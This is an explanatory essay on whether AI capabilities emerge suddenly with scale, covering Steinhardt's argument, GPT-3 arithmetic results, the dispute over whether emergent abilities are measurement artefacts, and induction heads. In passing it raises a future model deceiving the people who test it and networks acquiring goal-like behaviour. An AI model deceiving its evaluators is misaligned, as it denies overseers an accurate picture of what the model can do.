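1. In physics, biology, economics and computing, growth in quantity has often led to a change in kind. His cases include uranium, DNA, water, traffic, ants, transistors and cities.
2. Machine learning resembles biology, where he thinks such changes are most common. Evolution and training both work by long optimization, and both produce things whose parts are simple but whose combined behavior is hard to understand.
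3. Machine learning has already gone through four such changes. Cheaper storage made statistical learning practical by about 1995, and faster computers did the same for deep neural networks by about 2015. In 2020 a large language model proved able to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt (few-shot learning). In 2021 researchers reported that a network can suddenly begin to generalize long after it has memorized its training data (grokking).
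4. These changes have been coming closer together.
5. Researchers should therefore expect more changes that nobody can foresee by extending past trends. Some will be new kinds of failure, and researchers should start preparing for them now.

Steinhardt argued against forecasting AI only by extending trends. If trends keep breaking, he reasoned, a forecaster who takes trends seriously should expect them to break again. He still wanted to use data, and he thought experimental findings often hold up surprisingly well in new conditions. When a reader objected that he seemed to rank philosophical reasoning above experiment, he answered that he gave experiment about 70% of the weight.

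He called extrapolation from four examples "pretty sketchy," and turned to other sciences for a prior, an estimate of how common such changes are before looking at machine learning. He reported that this prior moved his views about as much as the four examples combined. He acknowledged that his list was probably biased, because he had picked examples that fit and was more likely to remember recent ones. But he had left out several ambiguous examples, predicted that a more careful list would support the same conclusion, and offered to bet on further shifts.

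The weakest step is the claim that the changes are speeding up. The shifts he dates to 1995 and 2015 took years and changed what a whole field worked on. Grokking, by contrast, is a laboratory finding about networks trained on artificial math problems. The 1990s may have produced equally interesting findings that nobody would now think to list. But his conclusion does not depend on this step, because four shifts in about 26 years would already be a reason to expect another.

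### Cheaper storage and faster computers

In 1949 Warren Weaver suggested using statistics to translate languages by machine. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988. A statistical translation program compares many sentences with their translations and estimates how likely each word in one language is to correspond to each word in the other, so nobody has to write grammar rules. IBM trained its model on a collection of 2.87 million sentences from Hansard, the record of the Canadian Parliament, which appears in both English and French.

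A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. If a sentence takes up 100 bytes, storing IBM's collection would have cost about $29,000 in 1981 and $2,600 in 1990. Steinhardt makes a similar comparison for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that researchers long used as a standard test. Storing it would have cost $4,000 in 1981 but a few dollars by 1998, when it was released.

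Statistical translation faced obstacles besides storage. The IBM researchers wrote that earlier attempts had failed because computers were too weak and little machine-readable text existed. They estimated that computers had become 100,000 times as fast since 1950. Statistical translation also didn't become possible at one particular price, and a well-funded laboratory could have bought the storage in 1981. As with the first operating systems, an old idea gradually became cheap enough to use.

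Researchers later shifted to deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculations. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won a photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labeled pictures. Researchers in 1990 could not realistically have trained a network that large or stored that many pictures. Simpler methods usually beat deep networks when data and computing power are scarce, but deep networks do much better when both are plentiful.

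This reversal can happen even if both methods improve gradually. Suppose that with n training examples, a simple method has an error rate of 0.2 + 0.2 × (1,000/n)^(1/2) and a deep network has an error rate of 0.6 × (1,000/n)^(1/4).

| Training examples | Errors, simple method | Errors, deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 21% | 11% |

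Both error rates fall smoothly, but the deep network becomes the better choice at about 47,000 examples. Anyone who compared the methods only at 1,000 examples would have dismissed the deep network.

Machine translation researchers spent years refining systems that translated phrase by phrase, with many features designed by hand. Neural networks that learned their own features replaced those systems and made most of that work obsolete. Researchers later found that they could simply adapt a large general-purpose language model to translate.

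These two shifts are good evidence that cheaper resources change what a field can do, but weaker evidence that a larger copy of the same system will gain new abilities. More storage would not have turned a 1981 translation program into a statistical one. People had to write a new program, just as Cohen had to write BitTorrent. Deep networks fit the second claim more closely, since much the same kind of network does badly when small and well when large, although researchers also had to find better designs and training methods.

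### A safety argument from complex systems

In a textbook, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, defines a complex system as one with many connected parts that together show features nobody can, in practice, work out by studying the parts separately. His main examples are ant colonies, economies and brains. He also counts deep networks, because researchers usually cannot match one artificial neuron to one feature of a picture, such as a cat's ear. He argues that unexpected properties can "switch on" as such systems grow, so a small system that works and is safe does not guarantee that a larger version will be safe, and developers should scale up cautiously. He adds that enlarging a safe, working system is still more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch.

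This argument needs much less support than Steinhardt's. A single counterexample, such as Haldane's giant, who would break his own legs, is enough to show that a safe system is not guaranteed to stay safe as it grows. But counterexamples do not show how often growth makes a safe system dangerous, so a developer cannot use them to decide how much caution is worthwhile.

Hendrycks also concedes that complexity depends partly on what people know. Physicists considered superconductivity complex until they explained it by the pairing of electrons, and then it seemed fairly simple. Calling a neural network complex therefore partly means that nobody understands it well yet. Better understanding could make its behavior at larger sizes easier to predict.

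Safety engineers use "emergence" in a related way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes safety as an emergent property because accidents can happen when components interact badly, even if every component meets its specification. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI systems, their developers and their surroundings as complex systems, in which small changes in the connections can have large effects and rare failures can spread. Both papers give reasons to test a model in the setting where people will use it. These reasons apply whatever the model's size, since a small model can also interact badly with a hospital's software.

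Some of the comparisons offered to the public are looser. The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* mentions water that boils out of its container, a room that ignites all at once when enough heat builds up, and carpenter ants, which are harmless in small numbers but can destroy a house as a colony. The water and the room change because they get hotter, not larger, and the damage to the house may be no more than the sum of what each ant does. These examples show that a gradual increase can end badly, but they give no particular reason to expect that of a neural network.

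### File sharing and online groups

The writer Clay Shirky applied Anderson's phrase "more is different" to people on the internet. One of his examples is pizza by the slice, according to Derek Sivers's notes on Shirky's 2010 book *Cognitive Surplus*. Where Shirky grew up, too few people wanted a single slice at three in the afternoon for anyone to sell it. At a busy corner in Manhattan, enough people wanted one to support a business. If one passerby in 1,000 wants a slice, a shop that 50 people pass in an hour will probably sell none in that time, while a shop that 20,000 people pass will sell about 20. Rare songs became easy to find on Napster for the same reason. Shirky also applied the idea to the chance that someone with a camera will be at an important event.

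Shirky put more weight on cost when he wrote about music. In his 2008 book *Here Comes Everybody*, according to Sivers's notes, Shirky said that record companies had provided a valuable service by copying and distributing music, and that their customers could now do this themselves. He compared the industry's lawsuits to one in which a French bus company sued several cleaning women, its former passengers, for carpooling to work. Shirky was explaining how people behave when it becomes easy to form groups, and the computers in his examples only connect them.

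Writers who mention Napster and AI together are usually discussing copyright. In *Generative AI and intellectual property* (2023), the analyst Benedict Evans points out that AI makes it practical to do on a massive scale what people could previously do only on a small one. He compares police who carry pictures of wanted people with police who put face-recognition cameras on every corner, and concludes that "a difference in scale can be a difference in principle." He means that society may want different rules for the two, and that the law can change.

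Evans also says that language models are "not Napster," because a model infers patterns from text instead of storing the text and distributing copies. This is a fair description of their purpose, though models do memorize some passages. His one remark about scale and ability, which he does not connect to file sharing, is that language models began to work when OpenAI trained them on far more text than anyone thought reasonable, and that too little text remained to repeat the increase.

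The lawyer Joshua Walker recalls hearing Napster's attorneys argue that the service was no different from driving one neighbor to another's house to share records. Walker replies that scale has a quality of its own. The record companies beat Napster in court and then lost much of their revenue, while owners of video did better by licensing their work to YouTube, and Walker draws a lesson from this for companies that collect training data. The Economist's *A battle royal is brewing over copyright and AI* and *Generative AI's Napster Moment*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compare AI to Napster for the same legal reasons.

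None of these writers uses file sharing to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and no well-known forecast of AI abilities appears to rest on it. Steinhardt comes closest, noting that ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, linked a few hundred computers for research, while the web links a billion and has transformed daily life. A forecast based on Napster would not be very convincing, because the network's growth gave users access to songs that other people already had, while the program itself learned nothing. A larger set of training text is likewise more likely to include a rare fact, but the model still has to learn it.

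### Cases in which growth changed nothing

A list of striking examples is almost no evidence about how common it is for systems to change in kind as they grow. People remember uranium because it explodes, but they rarely write about a warehouse that doubled in size and held twice as many boxes, or a phone book that grew and listed more numbers. Suppose that 10,000 kinds of systems have grown. If 1% of them changed in kind, a writer looking for examples would have 100 to choose from, and if 50% did, the writer would have 5,000. Either number is more than enough to fill a list with 20 striking examples.

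The examples disprove the claim that a larger system can only do more of the same, since one good counterexample is enough. Steinhardt, however, concluded that new behavior should be the default expectation in machine learning. That is a claim about how often new behavior appears. To test it, someone would have to choose a set of systems first and then count how many developed new behavior as they grew.

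AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In a 2020 summary, Katja Grace and colleagues reported ten clear cases in which a single advance was worth more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. These included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and a material discovered in 1987 that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and on average a trend had about one every thousand years.

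If 100 separate AI abilities each followed the same pattern, one of them would jump about every ten years. This estimate may be too high, since the group chose many of its trends because they seemed likely to contain a jump, and ordinary trends probably have fewer. But AI research moves much faster than most of these technologies did, so a rate per year may be the wrong measure and the estimate could also be too low.

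The survey counted sudden gains in a measured quantity, whether or not anything had changed in kind, which is different from measuring emergence. It would also have missed gradual changes such as specialization. One of the ten jumps was the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it. Its owners had decided to build a very big ship, but its size later gave it a use they had not planned. In 1866 it carried an entire transatlantic telegraph cable, a load that had required two ships in 1858. The survey's low rate is therefore some evidence against frequent sudden jumps in AI, but little evidence on whether larger systems gain new uses.

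### Choosing a field to compare with

The answer also depends on which systems one chooses for comparison, a group forecasters call a reference class. Someone who compares neural networks with living things will expect growth to bring new functions, while someone who compares them with databases will expect growth only to add records.

Steinhardt prefers biology, and hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, is one of his examples. It consists of four linked units. When one of them picks up oxygen, the others change shape slightly and pick it up more easily. A standard approximation for the share of the units that hold oxygen is

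S = p^h / (p^h + 26^h)

where p is the pressure of oxygen in millimeters of mercury and h measures how strongly the units affect one another. For hemoglobin h is about 2.7, and it would be 1 if the units acted independently. Oxygen pressure is about 100 in the lungs and may be 20 in a working muscle. With h at 2.7, hemoglobin is 97% full in the lungs and 33% full in the muscle, so it delivers 64% of its capacity. Independent units would deliver only 36%.

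A molecule with only one binding site cannot work this way, so size is necessary. Evolution also had to shape the links between the four units, because units that bound independently would do no better than one. Eyes also need both size and organization. Fruit flies see about as poorly as an animal can while still making out objects, and Steinhardt notes that even their eyes need 16,000 cells. Those cells must also be organized for the fly to see.

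After adding parameters to enlarge a neural network, a developer trains it, and training adjusts all the parameters together. Training can therefore produce a new internal arrangement without anyone designing it, whereas people had to design a better way to search when Gnutella became overloaded. This is the best reason to compare neural networks with organisms instead of uranium. The comparison is limited because evolution keeps what helps an animal reproduce, while the basic training of a language model favors whatever improves its predictions of text. A new arrangement will usually appear only if it helps with prediction or comes along with something that does.

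Steinhardt also considered economics, where findings from one place often don't hold in another. He thought machine learning was more like biology and physics because researchers can easily run controlled experiments on neural networks. The ease of running experiments is a good reason to expect researchers to discover reliable laws, but it has little bearing on how often growth produces something new.

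In 2023 he raised a different objection to his own comparisons, which was that ants, people and companies adapt and pursue goals, while artificial neurons do not. He replied that groups of neurons within a network might come to behave as if they had goals, and compared them to the compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can persist even when a person tries to get rid of them. That is possible, but a loose parallel with a human illness is weak evidence for it.

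### Structure from the parts and structure from the environment

Krakauer and colleagues divide emergence by where a system's structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, large numbers of simple parts following simple rules produce a complicated whole. For example, when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, they form quartz, a crystal that generates a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs its structure from a complicated environment, as organisms, brains and language models do.

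Size alone cannot determine what a network will do. A network trained on French poems would have very different abilities from an equally large one trained on records of chess games. Salt, by contrast, forms much the same cubes wherever it crystallizes.

The distinction makes uranium, ice and random networks poor guides to machine learning, but it does not rule out the biological cases. Krakauer and colleagues count bird flocks and insects' chemical trails as knowledge-in, because evolution shaped the rules each animal follows. The distinction therefore supports Steinhardt's choice of biology but excludes some of his other examples.

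It also makes new abilities less surprising. If human writing already contains most of what there is to know about arithmetic, then a model that learns arithmetic from it resembles a programmed computer. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information language contains, the weaker claims of emergence become. However, the danger of a new ability does not depend on whether it came from the training text. Knowing that it did may even be useful, because researchers could search the text for clues to what a larger model might learn. But as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows which tasks require only a larger network and which require a new organization inside it.

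### Whether "emergence" explains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, complained in a 2007 essay that people use the word "emergence" as if it were an explanation. He suggested deleting the word to see what is lost. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons" becomes "intelligence is a product of neurons," which is just as informative. A reader of either sentence still doesn't know how neurons produce intelligence or what to expect from a different set of neurons. He did not object to saying that one thing emerges from another if the speaker then describes the mechanism.

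One reply is that a word can be useful without explaining anything. Steinhardt uses "emergence" to name a pattern, and we can check whether a given system fits it. A tank of air doesn't fit if only the pressure changes as the tank fills. Shalizi, who also had doubts about the term, added to *Emergent Properties* in 2001 that he was fairly sure he could define the weakest sense of "emergence" in a measurable way.

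Yudkowsky's complaint is more damaging to the argument from analogy. Using the same word for uranium and cities does not make them alike. Uranium explodes because neutrons multiply, while large cities support rare trades because they have more customers. Evidence about either one applies to a neural network only if something similar happens in the network. Some mechanisms probably carry over. More parameters leave room for more structure, as more bases do in DNA, and cheaper computing makes old methods practical. Finding out whether anything in a network multiplies as neutrons do requires experiments on networks.

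### From "something new" to a particular ability

Even if all these objections fail and growth in AI systems very often produces something new, it does not follow that the next language model will be able to design a virus or deceive the people who test it. Frisch and Peierls could predict a chain reaction because they knew what neutrons do to uranium, and knowing that ants form trails and that cities support specialists would not have helped them. The general argument also does not show when a new ability will appear or whether it will be useful, harmless or dangerous.

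A general expectation of surprises can still justify general precautions. A town pays for a fire department without knowing which house will burn. Similarly, a developer who expects surprises can test each larger model for abilities that the previous one lacked, release it to a few users first, and keep the means to withdraw it. These precautions make sense even if a dangerous surprise is fairly unlikely, provided that the harm could be large and the burden of testing is small by comparison. More burdensome measures, such as not building a larger model at all, need stronger evidence about the particular danger. When Steinhardt went on to predict specific abilities, he relied on other kinds of reasoning.

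## Sudden gains in language models and the dispute over how they are measured

Researchers can train language models of several sizes and give them all the same tests to learn which abilities the larger ones gain. The results that started the debate came from GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

### Few-shot learning in GPT-3

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of solved examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. They called this few-shot learning. A prompt might contain 50 solved sums followed by "What is 48 plus 76?" The model's parameters do not change, so anything it learns from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt.

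"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports results for eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Each arithmetic test had 2,000 random problems. The models were scored on exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are fully correct, with no partial credit. The table gives the few-shot scores of six of the models on a trivia quiz and on addition.

| Parameters | Trivia questions | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
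|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 42% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 52% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 58% | 56% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 71% | 100% | 80.4% |

The trivia scores rose with each increase in model size. Scores on three-digit addition barely improved while the models grew more than 50-fold, then rose sharply. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 of the 2,000 sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 168, and GPT-3 got about 1,600.

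People often quote these results as 1%, 8% and 80%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) presents them as a case of abrupt improvement. It compares a model's general progress to a season's average weather, and its specific abilities to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict. The rounded figures match the original table, though the main text of the GPT-3 paper gives 80.2% for the largest model. But Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so their data cannot show whether accuracy climbed steadily across that 13-fold gap or jumped at some point within it.

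GPT-3 had probably not memorized the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 addition problems, written in two common ways, and found only 17 of them. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that GPT-3 was calculating. Its accuracy on three-digit sums rose with the number of examples in the prompt, from 34% with only an instruction to 66% with one example and 80% with 50.

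### A catalog of emergent abilities

Two years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered many such cases from published results. They narrowed Steinhardt's definition of emergence to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so, they reasoned, nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They plotted test scores against training compute and looked for scores that stayed near chance and then rose well above it.

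Three-digit addition counted as a sudden gain, starting at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3. So did higher scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Some methods of using a model also counted, such as asking it to write out its reasoning before answering a math problem, which began to help only at around 100 billion parameters.

One of their examples shows that a lack of improvement at smaller sizes doesn't rule out improvement at a larger one. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training method was at fault and suggested trying another. But PaLM, a later Google model, did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

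The size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. Models began to beat guessing on MMLU, or on large parts of it, at 175 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family, at 280 billion in Gopher and at 70 billion in Chinchilla, which was trained on much more text for its size. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter model called LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Unlike the critical mass of uranium-235, the threshold cannot be measured once and applied to every model.

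An ability's absence from smaller models is also weaker evidence than it seems that nobody could predict it in larger ones. Frisch and Peierls predicted a chain reaction in uranium before any lump of uranium had sustained one. Extending the flat line of smaller models' scores is only one way to forecast, and someone who understood how a model does addition might have a better one.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their work, that exact-match scoring could make steady improvement look sudden. For six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they also measured the loss on the correct answers. It fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed close to zero or to guessing. They considered the scoring explanation incomplete, because they saw the same sudden rises on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

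### How steady progress can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the point into a general objection. Suppose an answer consists of n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^n. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, p equals e^(−L), and

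accuracy = p^n = e^(−nL)

If the loss L falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly too. But an answer of n tokens is correct only if every token is right, which has a probability of about p^n. Accuracy can therefore stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply, and the effect gets stronger as n increases. The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps that must all succeed.

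| Chance of getting each step right | Average number right out of 30 | All of 5 steps right | All of 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 3% | 1 in a billion |
| 80% | 24 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 77% | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 95% | 74% |

Between the second row and the last, the number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of completing all 30 rises about 600-fold. A researcher who counts only complete successes therefore sees a model that seems unable to do the task and then usually can, even though counting correct steps would show steady progress.

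Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate a small change in a different way. The usual scoring gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. If the probability of the correct option rises from 24% to 26% while the other three stay close to 25%, the model's answer goes from wrong to right.

### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with size. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, the models improved smoothly with size.

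Next they gave the models more problems. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions, but will get about ten right on a test with 10,000. With enough problems, every model did better than guessing, even when scored by exact match, so the small models had a little of the ability they had seemed to lack.

They also reviewed the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% involved one of two measures, exact match or the usual multiple-choice scoring. Both are very common ways to score a test, so this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each. Their stronger evidence came from rescoring the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had improved suddenly. When they used the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities the model gives to all the options, the sudden improvements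 disappeared.

Some jumps may also have been luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures for each and results for about ten families of models, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations. Someone who searches that many combinations for a sudden rise will probably find a few by chance.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced sudden jumps on purpose, in image-processing networks where nobody had reported any. One set of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a score that counted only the pictures with error below a cutoff, and this score jumped at a certain network size. Another set learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly, but the share of sequences in which the network got every character right rose abruptly.

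The vision experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that this happened in any particular language model. The arithmetic test is more direct, but it used only four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, and a curve through so few points can look smooth even if the real one has a sharp bend.

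The original GPT-3 scores, which include a model at 13 billion parameters, suggest there may be such a bend. If a three-digit sum required three independent digits to be right, the chance of getting each one right would be the cube root of the exact-match accuracy. That comes to 11% for the smallest model, about what guessing would give, and 21% at 6.7 billion parameters. It then doubles to 44% at 13 billion and reaches 93% at 175 billion. The calculation is rough, because carrying makes the digits depend on one another and many of the answers have four digits. But it suggests that exact-match scoring hid some of the small models' progress and exaggerated the later rise, but did not create all of it.

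### When only the whole answer is useful

A phone number with nine of its ten digits correct won't reach the intended person, and a computer program with 29 of its 30 steps correct may not run at all. For tasks like these, exact match measures what the user needs, so a sudden rise in that score reflects a real change in what the model can be used for. The piano is a similar case, because three people could not move it and four could.

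Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure arguably depends on what people want. They also say they know of no studies on whether people judge a model's work in this all-or-nothing way. Partial success is useful in many tasks. A translation with one clumsy sentence in 30 is nearly as good as a perfect one, and a measure that gave it no credit would be misleading.

A jump in usefulness can still be predictable. Someone who knew that a model's success rate per step had risen from 80% to 90%, and expected the next model to reach 95%, could calculate that the success rate on 30-step tasks would rise from 4% to 21%. The forecast depends on measuring the steps separately and on the success rate per step continuing to improve smoothly.

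### Sharp changes on continuous measures

The dispute is mainly about whether models improve smoothly even when their scores jump. Scaling laws show smooth improvement only in the average loss, which could hide a sudden drop in the loss on a single skill such as addition. If there is such a drop, the scoring method alone does not explain a sudden rise in the score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and some were trained on many times more text than others. The researchers tested the models on 12 sets of questions and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when the smaller ones had trained for longer.

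On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 9. The value applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens, but it is striking that four such different tests shared it.

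The question format does not explain the pattern. Scores on RACE, a reading test, rose from the start, even though it also uses multiple-choice questions and gives the model solved examples first. Du and colleagues think difficulty explains the difference. RACE provides a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from high school, college and professional courses.

To check whether the scoring was responsible, they used two continuous measures on the two sets of exam questions. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as the ordinary score. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It squares the difference between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then adds the results, so a lower score is better.

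A model can improve its Brier score, where lower is better, without learning any answers, so the improvement before the threshold is not necessarily evidence for the other side. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it 100% will average 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% will always score 0.75. Switching from the first method to the second therefore halves the score. Du and colleagues found that their models were no better than this even spread until the loss reached the threshold. A similar effect may account for part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA.

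This is good evidence that some abilities begin at a definite point in a model's progress, at least for exam questions. Du and colleagues did not report continuous measures for the math problems, where exact-match scoring is most likely to mislead. Their curve also bent at the threshold rather than jumping, and scores then climbed gradually. The largest cluster in a random network grows the same way once it passes its threshold.

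### Opposite trends that cancel

A score can also stay flat because changes on different questions cancel out. If the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from 25% to 35% on half the questions and falls from 25% to 15% on the other half, the average stays at 25%.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined the results of 56 models on MMLU. They divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each group with a continuous measure based on the probability of the correct option. As training compute increased, models got worse and then better on the hardest questions. On the easiest, they got better, then somewhat worse, then steadily better. The two trends roughly canceled at first, so the overall score barely moved. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on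 the easy questions started improving again.

One MMLU question suggests why models might get worse before they get better as they grow. It asks which way heat doesn't flow, and the correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy." On average, the smaller models gave that answer only 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy," which would fit if the word "doesn't" were missing. A model that has learned nothing about heat will guess evenly among the answers. One that has learned some physics but tends to ignore the negation will do worse than chance, and one that also accounts for the negation will answer correctly.

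Part of the cancellation may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions, since they defined difficulty by how well the smaller models had done. If those models merely shared a tendency to choose option A, questions whose answer was A would count as easy and the rest as hard. As the tendency grew stronger, scores on the two groups would move in opposite directions. But this does not explain why scores on both groups later improve. Wu and Lo could also use the trends in the smaller models to forecast the later rise, which suggests that the groups reflect more than a shared tendency.

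Their results partly support both sides. They studied six tasks on which earlier work had reported emergent abilities. On one of them, answering questions in Persian, the sudden rise disappeared when they switched to the continuous measure, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. On MMLU and arithmetic, the score still rose sharply. The flat scores before the rise had hidden real changes in the smaller models, but all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the rise itself.

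The multiple-choice results point to a weakness in the original objection. All-or-nothing scoring produces a jump on a single question, but a test score is an average over many. If answers to different questions changed from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average would rise smoothly. A sudden rise requires many answers to change at about the same size. That could happen if the questions were about equally hard for the model, but it needs an explanation in a test that covers 57 subjects.

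### Later work

Small models trained on a single kind of problem offer a cleaner test because their loss measures one skill rather than an average over many. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that on such problems the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then dropped abruptly. Loss falls with every small gain in the probability of the right answer, so exact-match scoring cannot explain the drop. The tasks were artificial, however, and models may learn a skill more gradually from ordinary text because it mixes easy examples with hard ones.

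Recent surveys have not settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) accepts that a scoring threshold can turn smooth progress into a jump in scores, and proposes checks for claims of emergence. A claim is stronger if the change also appears with a different measure, on different subsets of the questions and with differently worded prompts, and stronger still if someone can identify the mechanism. Du and colleagues' exam results pass the first check, the change of measure, but three-digit addition in GPT-3 passes it only in part.

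### Which claims the objection affects

Wei and colleagues' term combines three claims: that large models can do something small ones cannot, that the change is sudden, and that nobody could have foreseen it. The objection applies mainly to the second and third. It showed that the scoring caused some of the sudden rises on published graphs, but not that it caused all of them. It also showed that some small models had a weak form of an ability they appeared to lack.

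Schaeffer and colleagues write in their paper that they do not rule out emergent abilities in large language models. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Readers who know only the interview may conclude that larger models do nothing new.

That conclusion does not follow. GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly four times out of five, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters did so less than once in 100 attempts. The smaller model is unusable as a calculator however its performance is measured. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing measure but grows smoothly on a finer one. That is doubtful under Wei and colleagues' definition, because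 a forecaster with the finer measure could have predicted the jump. The ability can still count under Steinhardt's definition, which includes gradual changes.

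## What changes inside a network when it gains a capability

When a model starts to give correct answers it did not give before, its parameters must have changed. In small networks, researchers have identified a few of these changes and followed them through training.

### A circuit for copying

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token and update those lists layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights, which add up to 1, to that token and the ones before it. It then adds information from those tokens to the current token's list, in proportion to the weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and training determines which tokens get high weights.

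Two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has stored at each token a record of the token before it, so the record at "Dursley" is "Mrs". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, gives a high weight to any token whose record matches the current token. At the second "Mrs", it gives a high weight to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred in the training text.

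Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much each model benefited from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until they had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and stayed there. A difference of 0.15 means the model typically gives the correct token a 16% higher probability at position 500 than at position 50, and a difference of 0.4 means 49% higher. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for large models was 1 or 2% of the way through training. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss, which a narrow skill such as arithmetic would hardly affect.

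Olsson and colleagues also altered the models to test whether induction heads cause the improvement in using earlier text. One-layer models never formed induction heads, because these depend on a head in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the previous token, one-layer models gained the ability to use earlier text, and larger models gained it sooner than they did without the change. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small trained models that had only attention layers, the models lost almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

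The researchers did not test the effect of removing induction heads from their largest models, and for some of these models they had saved only 15 copies during training. The evidence for their broader proposal, that induction heads account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt, is therefore mainly correlational. Induction heads could help with few-shot learning if they also match text that is similar but not identical, and the researchers found some heads that did this.

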